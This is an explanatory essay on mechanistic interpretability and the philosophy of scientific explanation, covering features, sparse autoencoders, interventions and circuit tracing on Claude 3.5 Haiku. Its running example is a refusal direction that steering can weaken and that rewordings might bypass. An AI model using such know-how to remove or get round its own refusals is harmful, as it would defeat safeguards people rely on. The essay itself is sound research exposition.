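# The scientific status of explanation in mechanistic interpretability

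## How researchers look inside a language model

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts and processes. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure sets these numbers, so developers do not choose them by hand. Most of this research now studies large language models, the networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

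Researchers usually study a language model from the outside, by giving it test questions and scoring the answers. But two models can give the same answers to every test question while computing them differently, one by a method that works on new cases and the other by a shortcut that fails on them. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives this as one reason to study a model's internals. The survey counts a study as mechanistic only if it engages with those internals and supports claims about cause and effect.

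### From text to the next word

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token. Tokens are words or fragments of words, and a program called a tokenizer splits the text into them. In an example from *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026), a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces each fragment with its number in a fixed vocabulary (359, 71 and 66291). The model then replaces each number with the token's embedding, a list of numbers learned during training. This list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

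Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text and passes these lists through a stack of layers. OpenAI's GPT-3, an early large model, has 96 layers. In each layer, small units called attention heads work in parallel to copy information from earlier positions to later ones. A block of neurons then transforms the list at each position separately. Keller and Eisenmann illustrate the first step with the word "bat", whose list may start out with traces of both the animal and the sport. If "baseball" came earlier in the text, attention copies that information to the list for "bat", and the traces of the animal can drop out.

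Both steps add their results to the list rather than overwriting it, so the list at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added since. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and it is useful to them because they can ask how much each component contributed to it. All the numbers computed along the way are called activations, and they change with every input, while the parameters stay fixed once training ends. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. A program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

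The role of layers is clearest in models with very few of them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) begins with a transformer that has no layers. Such a model has access only to the current token, so it can only learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". One layer of attention lets the model combine the current token with an earlier one. With two layers, heads can work in sequence, which lets the model continue a pattern that did not appear in its training data. Suppose the text contains "A B" and later "A" again. A head in the first layer has already marked B as the token that followed an A. A head in the second layer, working at the later A, matches that mark and raises the probability of B. Elhage and colleagues called this kind of second-layer head an induction head.

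### What training leaves behind

Training starts from random parameters. The procedure runs the model on a very large body of text, compares its prediction at each position with the token that came next, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make that token more likely. After many repetitions, the model predicts text well and can also do other things, such as translate or answer questions. Developers then adjust the parameters further using example conversations and people's ratings of the model's answers.

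Nobody in this process writes down how the model should translate, or which facts it should consult. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that neural networks "aren't built; they're grown". The developers know the hardware, the sequence of multiplications and the training goal, and they can print out every parameter, but they lack an account of the procedure those parameters carry out. Keller and Eisenmann point out that people could not predict many of the abilities that emerged from the objective, the training data and the architecture together. In late 2025, Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the page where the developer of Claude collects its interpretability research, began by saying of language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

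### Neurons, features and circuits

The obvious place to start is the single neuron, a unit in a network's hidden layers that has one activation at each position in the text. Barez and colleagues describe an ideal case in which a neuron has a large activation whenever the current word is "blue" and stays near zero otherwise. Raising or lowering that activation pushes the output towards or away from blue things. One could then fairly say that the neuron stands for blue.

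Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a neuron in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They looked for a subtle resemblance among these and found none, since the images they optimised to excite the neuron contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Connections between them are hard to interpret, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each could link any of 25 pairs of meanings.

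So researchers look for features instead. A feature is a pattern of activations, often a direction in activation space, taken to stand for something such as a concept. A direction specifies how the activations of many neurons change relative to one another. For example, one might rise, another rise half as much, and a third fall. The pattern can be strongly present even if none of its neurons means anything alone. In simple cases, a feature corresponds to a single neuron. InceptionV1 has a family of neurons that each respond to curves at one angle, and when Olah and colleagues slowly rotated a picture of a curve, one neuron became inactive as its neighbour became active. Neurons and attention heads are part of a model's design, whereas *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes features as "hypotheses about variables used by the model".

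Networks may mix features because overlapping them lets a network store more features than it has neurons, a hypothesis called superposition. In a middle layer of the image model InceptionV1, one neuron detects cars. Its incoming weights show that it responds to car windows in the upper part of the image patch and wheels in the lower part. Olah and colleagues expected another dedicated car neuron in the next layer, but found the car signal spread over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Cars and dogs seldom appear together, so later layers can still distinguish them, and the network saves a neuron. The extra features can fit because a space with a thousand dimensions has an enormous number of directions that are nearly at right angles to one another, though only a thousand can be at exact right angles.

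In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced superposition in small networks trained on artificial data. When each feature occurred only rarely, the networks represented more features than they had dimensions, with some interference between the features. Researchers disagree about how far this applies to large language models.

Researchers use a sparse autoencoder to separate overlapping features. It is a second network, trained to approximate each of the language model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. Each feature is a direction that starts without a name. To name one, researchers collect the passages in which it is most active and look for what they have in common, often using another language model to do this. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) gives a simple example, the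 word "growing" in a sentence, where just four features are active. Two of them capture the word form, "grow" with its "-ing" ending, and the four together seem to cover the word's role in the text. Even in this example, one automatic label looked somewhat inaccurate when checked against the passages behind it, so a feature's neat English name may not describe it accurately.

A circuit is a set of connected parts that researchers say carry out a particular computation together. For example, neurons that detect wheels and windows form a small circuit with the car neuron they feed into. The two attention heads that continue a repeated pattern form another circuit, which is more typical of language models because its parts sit in different layers and do different jobs.

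Probes are older and simpler than these methods. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations. To learn whether a layer carries grammatical information, a researcher records its activations for thousands of words, labels each word with its part of speech, and trains the classifier on some of them. If the classifier then labels the remaining words correctly, the activations contain that information, but this doesn't show whether the model uses it.

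### Changing what happens inside

That gap is why researchers use interventions. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides the field's methods into those that observe a network and those that alter it to see what follows. Three kinds of alteration are common.

In ablation, a researcher removes some of a model's internal activity, for instance by holding a neuron at zero, and checks what the model can no longer do. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), a note by Chris Olah, collects early examples. When Bau and colleagues switched off certain neurons in a network that generates images, trees disappeared from the pictures. Hilton and colleagues made a game-playing agent unable to detect one particular enemy while leaving its other skills intact.

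Patching replaces some of a model's activations on one input with its activations on another. For example, a researcher might run a model on "The Colosseum is in the city of" and then on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and copy the activations at one spot from the second run into the first. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that spot carried information about which landmark the sentence concerns. If the answer doesn't change, the researcher tries another spot, and gradually maps where the information travels.

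Steering pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction while the model runs. In the best-known case, Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 a single direction in the residual stream that moves a chat model towards or away from refusing requests. Barez and colleagues caution that the model may also represent refusal in several other places and forms, so successful steering with one direction does not show that it is the model's only representation of refusal.

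### An easier subject than a brain

Neuroscientists also record, remove and stimulate activity, but under far worse conditions. Olah's 2021 note lists the differences. A neuroscientist can record from a limited number of cells, with noise, for a limited time, after which the cells have changed or the animal has died. In an artificial network, researchers can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs and return to the same neurons the next day. Neuroscientists have put great effort into mapping which cells connect to which, but even a complete map would not give the strength of each connection. In an artificial network, those strengths are parameters stored in a file.

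Researchers can also repeat experiments exactly. A chatbot's replies can vary because a program picks each token at random, but the calculation behind the probabilities is a fixed function, so the same input gives the same activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that researchers can intervene at any point and with any precision. Different laboratories can also study the same model. Everyone with a copy of InceptionV1 can find the car neuron in the same place, whereas neuroscientists studying different brains are studying different cells.

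These advantages have limits. Olah counted about 1,000 distinct neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, compared with about 150 million in the first visual area of the human brain, and a patient team can study 1,000 neurons one by one. Current language models are far too large for that, so software now does much of the searching and labelling. Outsiders often cannot access the activations of commercial models. Access also does not amount to understanding. Ba (2025) notes in *Mechanistic Interpretability* that, after a decade of great advances in recording brain activity, neuroscience still has no mechanistic theory that links computation to intelligent behaviour.

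### Reverse engineering as the original aim

For decades most people in the field thought neural networks were black boxes that nobody could open. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, credits Olah as one of the first to attempt a systematic programme for opening them. In *Zoom In*, the programme's manifesto, Olah and colleagues compared themselves to early microscopists and made three claims that they called speculative: features are the basic units of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different models. They took the format from the biologist Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims have lasted and the third was badly wrong, but Olah and colleagues thought that risk acceptable for the sake of making a strong statement.

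They also wanted their work to be testable in the way natural science is. They argued that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when the weights change. For the curve neurons, they also set the weights by hand, following their own account of how curve detection works, and the handmade neurons behaved much like the originals. This rigour limited the scope of their work, since a claim about a dozen neurons is much narrower than a claim about a whole model.

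Elhage and colleagues extended the programme to language models in 2021 and gave its aim the standard form. They proposed to reverse engineer transformers, much as a programmer can sometimes work back from a compiled program, the string of machine instructions that a computer runs, to source code that people can read. They were motivated by safety, because makers and users of large models were still discovering unknown abilities and problems years after training. Reverse engineering might explain the known problems, reveal unknown ones, and perhaps even anticipate those of more powerful models that did not exist yet. Their own analysis was modest by comparison. It covered attention-only models with at most two layers, and left out the blocks of neurons because they had made much less progress in understanding them.

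*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) explained the comparison with software. The parameters correspond to the compiled program, the activations to the computer's memory while it runs, and a neuron or feature to a variable, a named place in that memory. Olah argued that finding the variables comes first, because a line of code such as "y = x + 5" means nothing to a reader who does not know what x and y are. No one could check a model's behaviour on every possible text, but he was hopeful because the parameters, like a program, are a finite description of what happens on all inputs. He warned against expecting short answers, since the work should be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large and complicated piece of software.

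The field's goal remained ambitious as it grew. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a 2024 review, still defined the goal as a complete specification of a network's computation, potentially as explicit as pseudocode, the informal notation programmers use to sketch an algorithm. The models studied also became larger. Anthropic's researchers applied a sparse autoencoder to a one-layer transformer in October 2023 and to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in May 2024. By March 2025 they were tracing step by step how another commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, produces its response to a single prompt.

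If an explanation is to help anticipate problems, as the reasons from 2021 require, it has to hold for inputs that nobody has tried. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) revisited those reasons and suggested checking whether an explanation helps predict more about what the model will do than just reading the prompt would. Even a repeatable finding about the inside of a model may not explain what the model does. For example, researchers can find the refusal direction, intervene on it and change the model's answers, with the same result each time. They may have explained why the model refuses, or they may only have found something that happens to change whether it refuses.

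## Deciding what would count as an explanation or a theory

Suppose someone asks a chat model how to build a bomb at home, and it refuses. If asked why, a researcher could truthfully say that its developers trained it to refuse such requests, that the prompt contained the word "bomb", or that activity along the refusal direction was high when the model began its reply. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about which true statements about an event explain it. Their main proposals concern laws, mechanisms and interventions, and each leads to a different judgement of what researchers know about this refusal.

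### Laws, mechanisms and interventions

In 1948, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that a scientific explanation is a deduction of the event from true premises, at least one of which is a general law. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) contrasts a law, such as that all gases expand when heated at constant pressure, with a statement that could only be true by coincidence, such as that every member of a certain school board in 1964 was bald.

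Explaining the refusal in this way takes two premises. The first is a law that this model refuses whenever activity along the refusal direction passes a certain level. The second is that the bomb request pushed activity past that level. The refusal follows from these premises, and anyone can apply the same law to the next request. Establishing the law is the hard part, because a researcher who has checked a thousand English prompts may have found a pattern that, like the one about the bald school board, holds for the cases checked but fails for others, such as requests in Zulu or in verse.

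Even a reliable law can fail to explain what it predicts. *When mechanistic models explain* (Craver, 2006) gives the example of a barometer, which people can use to predict sunny weather although its reading doesn't explain the weather. Similarly, people can use Snell's law to calculate how far light will bend in glass without understanding why it bends. Some part of a language model might become active on every harmful request but have no influence on the reply. A researcher could use that activity to deduce each refusal correctly, but the activity wouldn't explain the refusals.

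In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) start instead from neurobiology and molecular biology, where scientists usually explain something by describing how it comes about. They define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. When one nerve cell signals to another, for example, it releases molecules that drift across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its voltage. The molecules and receptors are entities, and drifting and binding are activities. The organisation matters because the cells have to be close together and the steps have to happen in order. A complete description of a mechanism includes how each step brings about the next.

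For the refusal, the starting condition is the tokenised request, and the finishing condition is a high probability for a token that opens a refusal. The refusal direction is only the middle of the chain between them. A full account would also identify the attention heads that carry information about "build" and "bomb" to the last position, the neurons that turn this information into activity along the refusal direction, and the later components that respond to this activity by raising the score of the refusing token.

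Mechanists don't offer a set of criteria for deciding when such an account is good enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* notes that they have generally avoided giving necessary and sufficient conditions for something to be a mechanism. They also disagree considerably about what causation is, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

In Craver's summary of James Woodward's 2003 account, an explanation lets someone work out how a system would behave under different circumstances or interventions, and a deeper explanation covers more of them. For a model's refusal, these could include what the model would have done if the request had been about a bath bomb, if the user had claimed to be a bomb-disposal officer, or if a researcher had removed all activity along the refusal direction. The experiments on the refusal direction show what happens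 after that removal, but they give little help in predicting how the model would respond to the bath bomb request.

Craver uses Woodward's idea to argue that it's worth looking for mechanisms even when simple regularities already give good predictions. He illustrates this with Daniel Povinelli's experiments, in which chimpanzees used a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a small trap in its floor. Only three of seven learned to avoid the trap, by inserting the stick at the end furthest from the peanut. When Povinelli turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and harmless, they went on using the far end. They had apparently learned a rule without learning why it worked, so they couldn't tell when it no longer mattered. Similarly, someone who knows only that a certain direction in a model's activations correlates with refusals can't tell whether the correlation will hold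 for a new kind of prompt.

By Woodward's standard, then, the refusal direction already provides a shallow explanation. A mechanist would call it part of an explanation, and a follower of Hempel would not call it an explanation without a law. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, hold that the field's ultimate goal is mechanistic explanation, and that a key virtue of such explanations is that they show where to intervene. On that view, researchers use interventions to find and test a mechanism, and a single successful intervention is an early step in that process.

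### From a description to a mechanism

There are intermediate stages between knowing nothing about the causes of a behaviour and knowing its mechanism. The lowest is what Craver calls a phenomenal model and Williams and colleagues call a descriptive one. It matches a system's inputs to its outputs without describing what connects them. Ptolemy's model of the heavens predicted where the planets would appear, but nobody now thinks its circles upon circles explain why the planets move. A small classifier that predicts from a prompt whether a chat model will refuse would also be a descriptive model, however accurate it was.

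A mechanism sketch describes some of a mechanism's parts and activities and leaves gaps. "The middle layers detect harm and the later layers produce a refusal" would be a sketch. Craver warns about the verbs in such sentences, which he calls filler terms. Words such as "encode", "process" and "represent", all very common in the literature on language models, often stand for an activity that nobody has yet described. This is harmless while everyone treats the words as placeholders, but people who forget to do so have only an illusion of understanding.

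A how-possibly account describes parts and activities that would produce the behaviour if they existed. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, as Craver notes, but most people don't multiply that way. A programmer could write a refusal procedure with a list of forbidden topics and a score for the user's apparent intent, and tune it until it refused exactly the same test prompts as the chat model. A how-actually account describes the parts and activities that in fact produce the behaviour. Accounts between these extremes are more plausible the better they fit what researchers already know about the system.

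These labels mix two scales, which *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation* credits Craver with distinguishing. One runs from a sketch to a complete description, the other from a possible mechanism to the actual one. An account can be far along one scale and not the other. A rough sketch may be right about everything it includes. A circuit diagram with forty labelled components may be only a how-possibly account, although its detail is easy to mistake for evidence that it is correct.

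David Kaplan and Craver turned the second scale into a rule in 2011. As *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) states it, a model has explanatory force only if at least some of its variables, and the dependencies between them, correspond to the components, activities, organisation and causal structure of the real system. The programmer's score for apparent intent would have to correspond to something in the network, perhaps a direction or a group of neurons, that responds to the same inputs and has the same effects. If the network contains nothing of the kind, the program may still predict the refusals well, but it doesn't explain them.

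Craver's main historical case shows how difficult it can be to establish such a correspondence. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the action potential, the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve fibre. They based the equations partly on laws of physics and chemistry, the kind of laws Hempel required of an explanation, and scientists could use them to predict electrical properties of many kinds of neuron in many species. Hodgkin and Huxley nevertheless insisted that they had not explained the action potential. The equations did not describe the parts of the underlying mechanism, and the explanation came gradually as later researchers discovered its details.

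In artificial networks, one of the best examples of a how-actually account is the work on curve detectors in the image model InceptionV1, which Kästner and Crook (2024) reconstruct in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*. The researchers traced the connections from the curve neurons back to the input, through five layers and about 50,000 parameters. They also considered whether the neurons recognised a limited set of curved objects rather than curves in general. Tests with artificial images counted against this, because the neurons responded to curves of any colour, whether or not they were filled in. Finally, the researchers made copies of the neurons by hand.

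Kästner and Crook regard the handmade version as a severe test, which the account would probably have failed if it were false. On its own, a working copy shows only that the algorithm can produce the behaviour, just as the marked sticks can be used to multiply. This copy is stronger evidence because the researchers had worked out the algorithm's structure from the original weights. No one has done this for a refusal in a large chat model.

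Some philosophers deny that an explanation must match a system's real parts. *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation* argues that psychologists' models of object recognition and categorisation can meet the standards for explanation without being mechanistic. Such a model might describe how people compare a new object with remembered examples, without specifying which brain cells do what. If that is right, a description of a language model's overall strategy could also explain its behaviour. There would still need to be evidence that the language model follows this strategy, because many strategies can give the same answers.

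### A definition for interpretability

In their first paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi combined these ideas into a definition. An explanation counts as mechanistic interpretability only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation concerns the network that turns text into probabilities for the next token, not the product around the network, which picks the tokens and may also search the web or call other programs. If a separate filter blocked the bomb request before it reached the model, studying the model's activations would not explain the refusal. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that this boundary reflects the field's history, and that someone could study whole systems in the same causal way. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) defends research that uses only a model's ordinary inputs and outputs, and argues that such experiments are testable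 and can cope with large models and complex behaviour. An explanation that isn't model-level may therefore still be good, though it belongs to a different field.

An ontic explanation refers to things that really exist in the model. "The model is afraid of getting into trouble" might help a user guess which requests it will refuse, but it is only a rule of thumb unless something in the network corresponds to that fear. What counts as real inside a network is less obvious. Rabiza (2024) acknowledges this problem in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* and assumes for the sake of argument that neurons are mathematical abstractions of the physical hardware. Features are harder to defend in this way because researchers only infer them.

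A causal-mechanistic explanation follows a continuous chain of causes from the input to the behaviour. This excludes correlations alone, appeals to purpose, such as that the model refuses in order to protect people, and appeals to a general law with no account of the steps. Finally, a falsifiable explanation makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong. For example, if activity along one direction causes all of a model's refusals, removing that activity should end them. If the model still refused, that would count against the explanation.

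Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that a network that does well on new inputs contains an implicit explanation that researchers can extract. Such a network must have picked up regularities in its training data, because memorised answers would not help with inputs it has never seen. They compare this to a swinging pendulum, where a long record of positions reduces to an equation and a starting point. A network that has learned a regularity similarly has a compact internal structure that produces many correct answers. Its internal computations are the reasons for its output, and they make up the implicit explanation. They concede that parts of a network may consist of memorised answers or faulty rules of thumb, in which case the extracted explanation will be less interesting.

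This lets them distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match, meaning that the activations it predicts at each layer are close to the model's own over a stated range of inputs. The programmer's refusal procedure could be perfectly behaviourally faithful without being explanatorily faithful at all. The range is part of the claim because an explanation that is faithful on English requests may not be faithful on requests in other languages.

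They are similarly strict about the word "represent", and borrow three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Suppose a researcher proposes that some pattern of activations represents the harmfulness of a request. First, the pattern must carry information about harmfulness, which is all that a successful probe shows. Second, the model must use that information, so removing it should make the model worse at the task. Third, the pattern must be able to misrepresent, so copying it from a harmful request into a harmless one should make the model more likely to treat the harmless request as harmful.

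None of this guarantees that people could understand the explanation once they had extracted it. A model might rely on concepts that nobody can translate into human terms, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts. They call the opposite hope the principle of explanatory optimism. In its strong form, people could understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence within some class of complexity, given enough time and good tools. In its weak form, they could understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the class for others to define and don't argue that either form is true, but they describe the weak form as a condition for the field's success. If someone refuted it, they write, researchers should consider working on something else.

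### Choosing between valid explanations

A record of every multiplication and addition the model performs on the bomb request would meet all four conditions of the definition, and its intermediate steps would match the model's exactly. But reading it would not help anyone understand the model's response. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such a record the straightforward explanation of a network, and observe that it even amounts to a formal proof that this input gives this output.

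Their second paper therefore adds a list of explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Chughtai et al. and Stander et al. had each analysed how networks learn the same algorithmic task, and arrived at mechanisms that both looked valid but contradicted each other. Without agreed criteria, researchers have no good reason to choose one over the other.

Many of the virtues are probabilities. Let *E* be an explanation and *x* the observations that researchers used to construct it. The accuracy of *E* is the probability of *x* if *E* is true. Its fruitfulness is the probability, if *E* is true, of observations that the researchers didn't have when they constructed it. An account of refusal built from English prompts would be fruitful if it also predicted refusals in French. An explanation is more precise if it concentrates its predictions on a few outcomes,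 which also makes it riskier. A high prior probability, meaning that the explanation was likely given what people already knew, can also count in its favor.

Co-explanation measures how well an explanation connects separate observations:

$$\mathrm{CoEx}(E)=\log\frac{P(x\mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i\mid E)}$$

The top of the fraction is the probability of all the observations together, and the bottom is the product of their individual probabilities. The result is positive when the explanation makes the observations more likely to occur together than they would be if they were independent. For instance, if one direction controls refusals about both bombs and poisons, then seeing that its removal ends refusals about bombs makes it more likely that refusals about poisons will end too. Unification is the average of this quantity over all the observations that researchers might have made. The list uses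 separate terms, descriptiveness and power, for how well an explanation accounts for individual observations.

The remaining virtues are consistency, simplicity, falsifiability, appeal to general laws and being hard to vary. The physicist David Deutsch proposed the last of these, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi give it a formula. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit to it increases

$$\log P(x\mid E)-k(E)$$

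where *k* is the complexity of the explanation. In other words, no small change improves the fit by more than it costs in added complication. An account of refusal that can absorb every counterexample by adding one more feature is easy to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rank this virtue with simplicity and fruitfulness as the most important for choosing between valid explanations. Simplicity is also the least settled of them. It could mean the number of things the explanation mentions, the length of its description or the length of the shortest program that would generate it, and these can rank two explanations differently.

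Ayonrinde and Jaburi then used the list to assess four methods. Only one, compact proofs, is new to this report. In this method, researchers use an explanation of a model to prove that the model's accuracy on a task is at least a certain value. A better explanation lets them prove a value closer to the true accuracy, with less computation. The table gives their main judgements of the four methods.

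| Method | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering (grouping similar inputs or activations and letting a typical member stand for each group) | Falsifiable; fewer groups make it simpler | No causal chain; unusual inputs can spoil its predictions |
| Sparse autoencoders | Falsifiable; researchers test them on new data; one list of features serves a whole layer | May be easy to vary, since some features have little effect on the output |
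| Circuits | Causal; falsifiable; accurate under interventions | Little connection between circuits, and few general laws about them |
| Compact proofs | Reward accuracy and simplicity directly; usually require a causal explanation | No known way to get informative guarantees for much larger models |

These are the judgements of two people using their own rubric, and they concern methods, so a particular circuit could be much better or worse than the table suggests. The assumption that simple explanations are more likely to be true is also less safe for neural networks than for physics. If a model relies on a collection of faulty rules of thumb, the true account of it will be long, and a short one will be wrong even if it fits most cases. Still, the list shows that researchers have put most of their effort into accuracy and much less into connecting one explanation with another.

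### From one refusal to a theory

Some answers to the question about the bomb request are compatible with each other. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), classifies explanations along four axes: level of organisation, mode of analysis, temporal scope and scope of generalisation. It uses these axes to map current research on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, and grokking, in which a network starts to handle new cases long after it has memorised its training data. The taxonomy is also meant to clarify what a more mature science of language models would require.

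Explanations of refusal can differ along the same axes. An explanation might concern one neuron, a circuit or the behaviour of the whole model. A researcher might reach it by taking the trained network apart or by making a statistical argument about learning. It might cover weeks, if it is that the developers trained the model to refuse, or a fraction of a second, if it is that the refusal direction was active. Both explanations can be correct. Finally, an explanation might apply to one prompt, one model or every model trained in a similar way.

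Someone could completely explain why a model refused one request about a bomb without having a theory of refusal. A theory would be a connected set of general claims that explains refusals across many requests and models, specifies where those claims stop applying, and predicts new cases. It might predict, for example, which kinds of training produce a single refusal direction and which rewordings of a request would bypass it. By that measure, the field is at an early stage. Keller and Eisenmann conclude that current methods typically explain only a narrow subset of a language model's capabilities, prompts or neurons.

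Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the field should try harder to find general laws. They draw on the philosopher Wilhelm Windelband, who in 1894 distinguished sciences that look for laws from those that describe particular things in ever more detail. They worry that researchers who count and label all the features in a model resemble a biologist who names every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the species evolved or interact. They think fields that look for laws have tended to progress faster, and they hope that several existing programmes for a theory of deep learning will supply some.

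Biology is a good test of this demand because it explains a great deal with few laws. Machamer and colleagues write that the traditional idea of a universal law has few, if any, applications in neurobiology or molecular biology. Ohm's law describes part of what happens when a nerve cell sends a signal, but no law describes how proteins bind to regions of DNA. Biologists can still work out what would happen if things were different. For example, they might be able to predict that a protein would bind more tightly if a single base in a stretch of DNA were changed and the cell made the protein as usual. This regularity is not a coincidence, even though no one has stated it as a law. Anyone who requires a law before calling a finding about a language model an explanation would also have to reject many explanations in biology.

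The field should still produce a theory, though. Biology has general claims with a known range, and most of them describe types of mechanism. Biologists' account of how cells make proteins applies across an enormous range of organisms, and they know many of the exceptions. The theory of evolution explains how the beetles are related. Biologists extend such claims by comparing each new case with the ones they have studied, and interpretability researchers could do the same. Induction heads are a promising example, since Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite evidence that models reuse them for many tasks. But organisms share mechanisms largely because they share ancestors, while language models share a design and much of their training text. Only experiments can show whether that is enough to give the models the same mechanisms.

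Generality alone isn't enough for a theory either. elsiejang1's *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science* gives the example of scaling laws, which describe how models improve regularly with more data and computing power. Companies base enormous investments on these laws, although nobody has a theoretical foundation for them. Like Snell's law, they are reliable for calculation but don't explain why they hold. The essay points out that this is common in history, since people had steam engines before thermodynamics and vaccines before germ theory.

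### Explanation for a purpose

One objection to all these standards is that what counts as a good explanation depends on what someone wants it for. Williams and colleagues criticise the search for a network's one true set of parts on these grounds. Biologists study the same animal as a member of an ecosystem, as a set of organs and as a mass of interacting molecules, and none of these levels is more truly the mechanism than the others. Williams and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for their purpose. They add that this work should include studies of behaviour, because an unexpected failure can show which mechanisms are worth looking for.

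Ayonrinde and Jaburi partly agree with Williams and colleagues. They hold that the best explanation depends on how much precision the user needs and which concepts the user starts with. Even a sparse autoencoder, which finds features without human labels, relies on the assumption that features are directions and that few are active at once. A different assumption would give a different list of features. But they also hold that each network has a single underlying explanation to which other accounts are more or less faithful, which is in tension with the view of Williams and colleagues.

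Craver offers a way to keep both points. The context determines exactly what needs explaining and how much detail is enough, but not whether the explanation is true. Once people have settled what needs explaining and in how much detail, whether a given fact is relevant is an objective matter.

A short answer is not enough for some purposes. Kästner and Crook argue that safety requires understanding how a system works as a whole, because nobody can test it on every input. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label as the influential part of the picture would not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers found the reason in neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, and this finding let them predict the effects of other labels.

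We can judge the refusal direction in the same way. A developer who wants a model to refuse fewer harmless requests may need to know only that weakening activity along this direction does this, and can test for side effects. A regulator who wants assurance that the model will refuse to help build a bomb, whatever the language or wording of the request, needs to know what produces the activity and what else could cause or prevent a refusal.

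## Reading what developers report about frontier models

A regulator's questions about refusal apply above all to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Much of the published research on their internals comes from Anthropic, which studies successive versions of Claude.

### Tracing one answer

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described a method for following a model's computation on a single prompt. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

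Because most neurons are polysemantic, the method begins by training a second network, called a transcoder, that uses features in place of neurons. A transcoder learns to compute a neuron block's output from its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder rewrites existing activations. In the version Ameisen and colleagues use, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of the neuron blocks at that layer and all later ones. Their largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features.

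Replacing the neurons with the features gives a replacement model that roughly copies the original. On a small 18-layer test model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original for 50% of prompts. The test excluded easy tokens, meaning those the original predicted with more than 80% confidence.

To match the original model more closely, the researchers build a separate local replacement model for each prompt. They add error terms to correct for what the transcoder missed, and they fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each position copies from each earlier one, at their values from the original run. The outputs then match exactly on that prompt by construction, so the match isn't evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to an approximation of a curve near one point, which is exact at that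 point and becomes less accurate further away.

With the attention patterns and a few scaling factors fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here *a* is the activation of the source feature *s*, and *w* is the combined weight of all the direct routes from *s* to the target feature *t*. A feature's total input is the sum of the contributions it receives. An attribution graph is the network of all these contributions, and its nodes are features, input tokens, error terms and possible outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes the least influential. This pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes remain, and a researcher groups those with similar meanings by hand.

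Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised a similar sentence or worked out the state first. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut alongside this two-step route.

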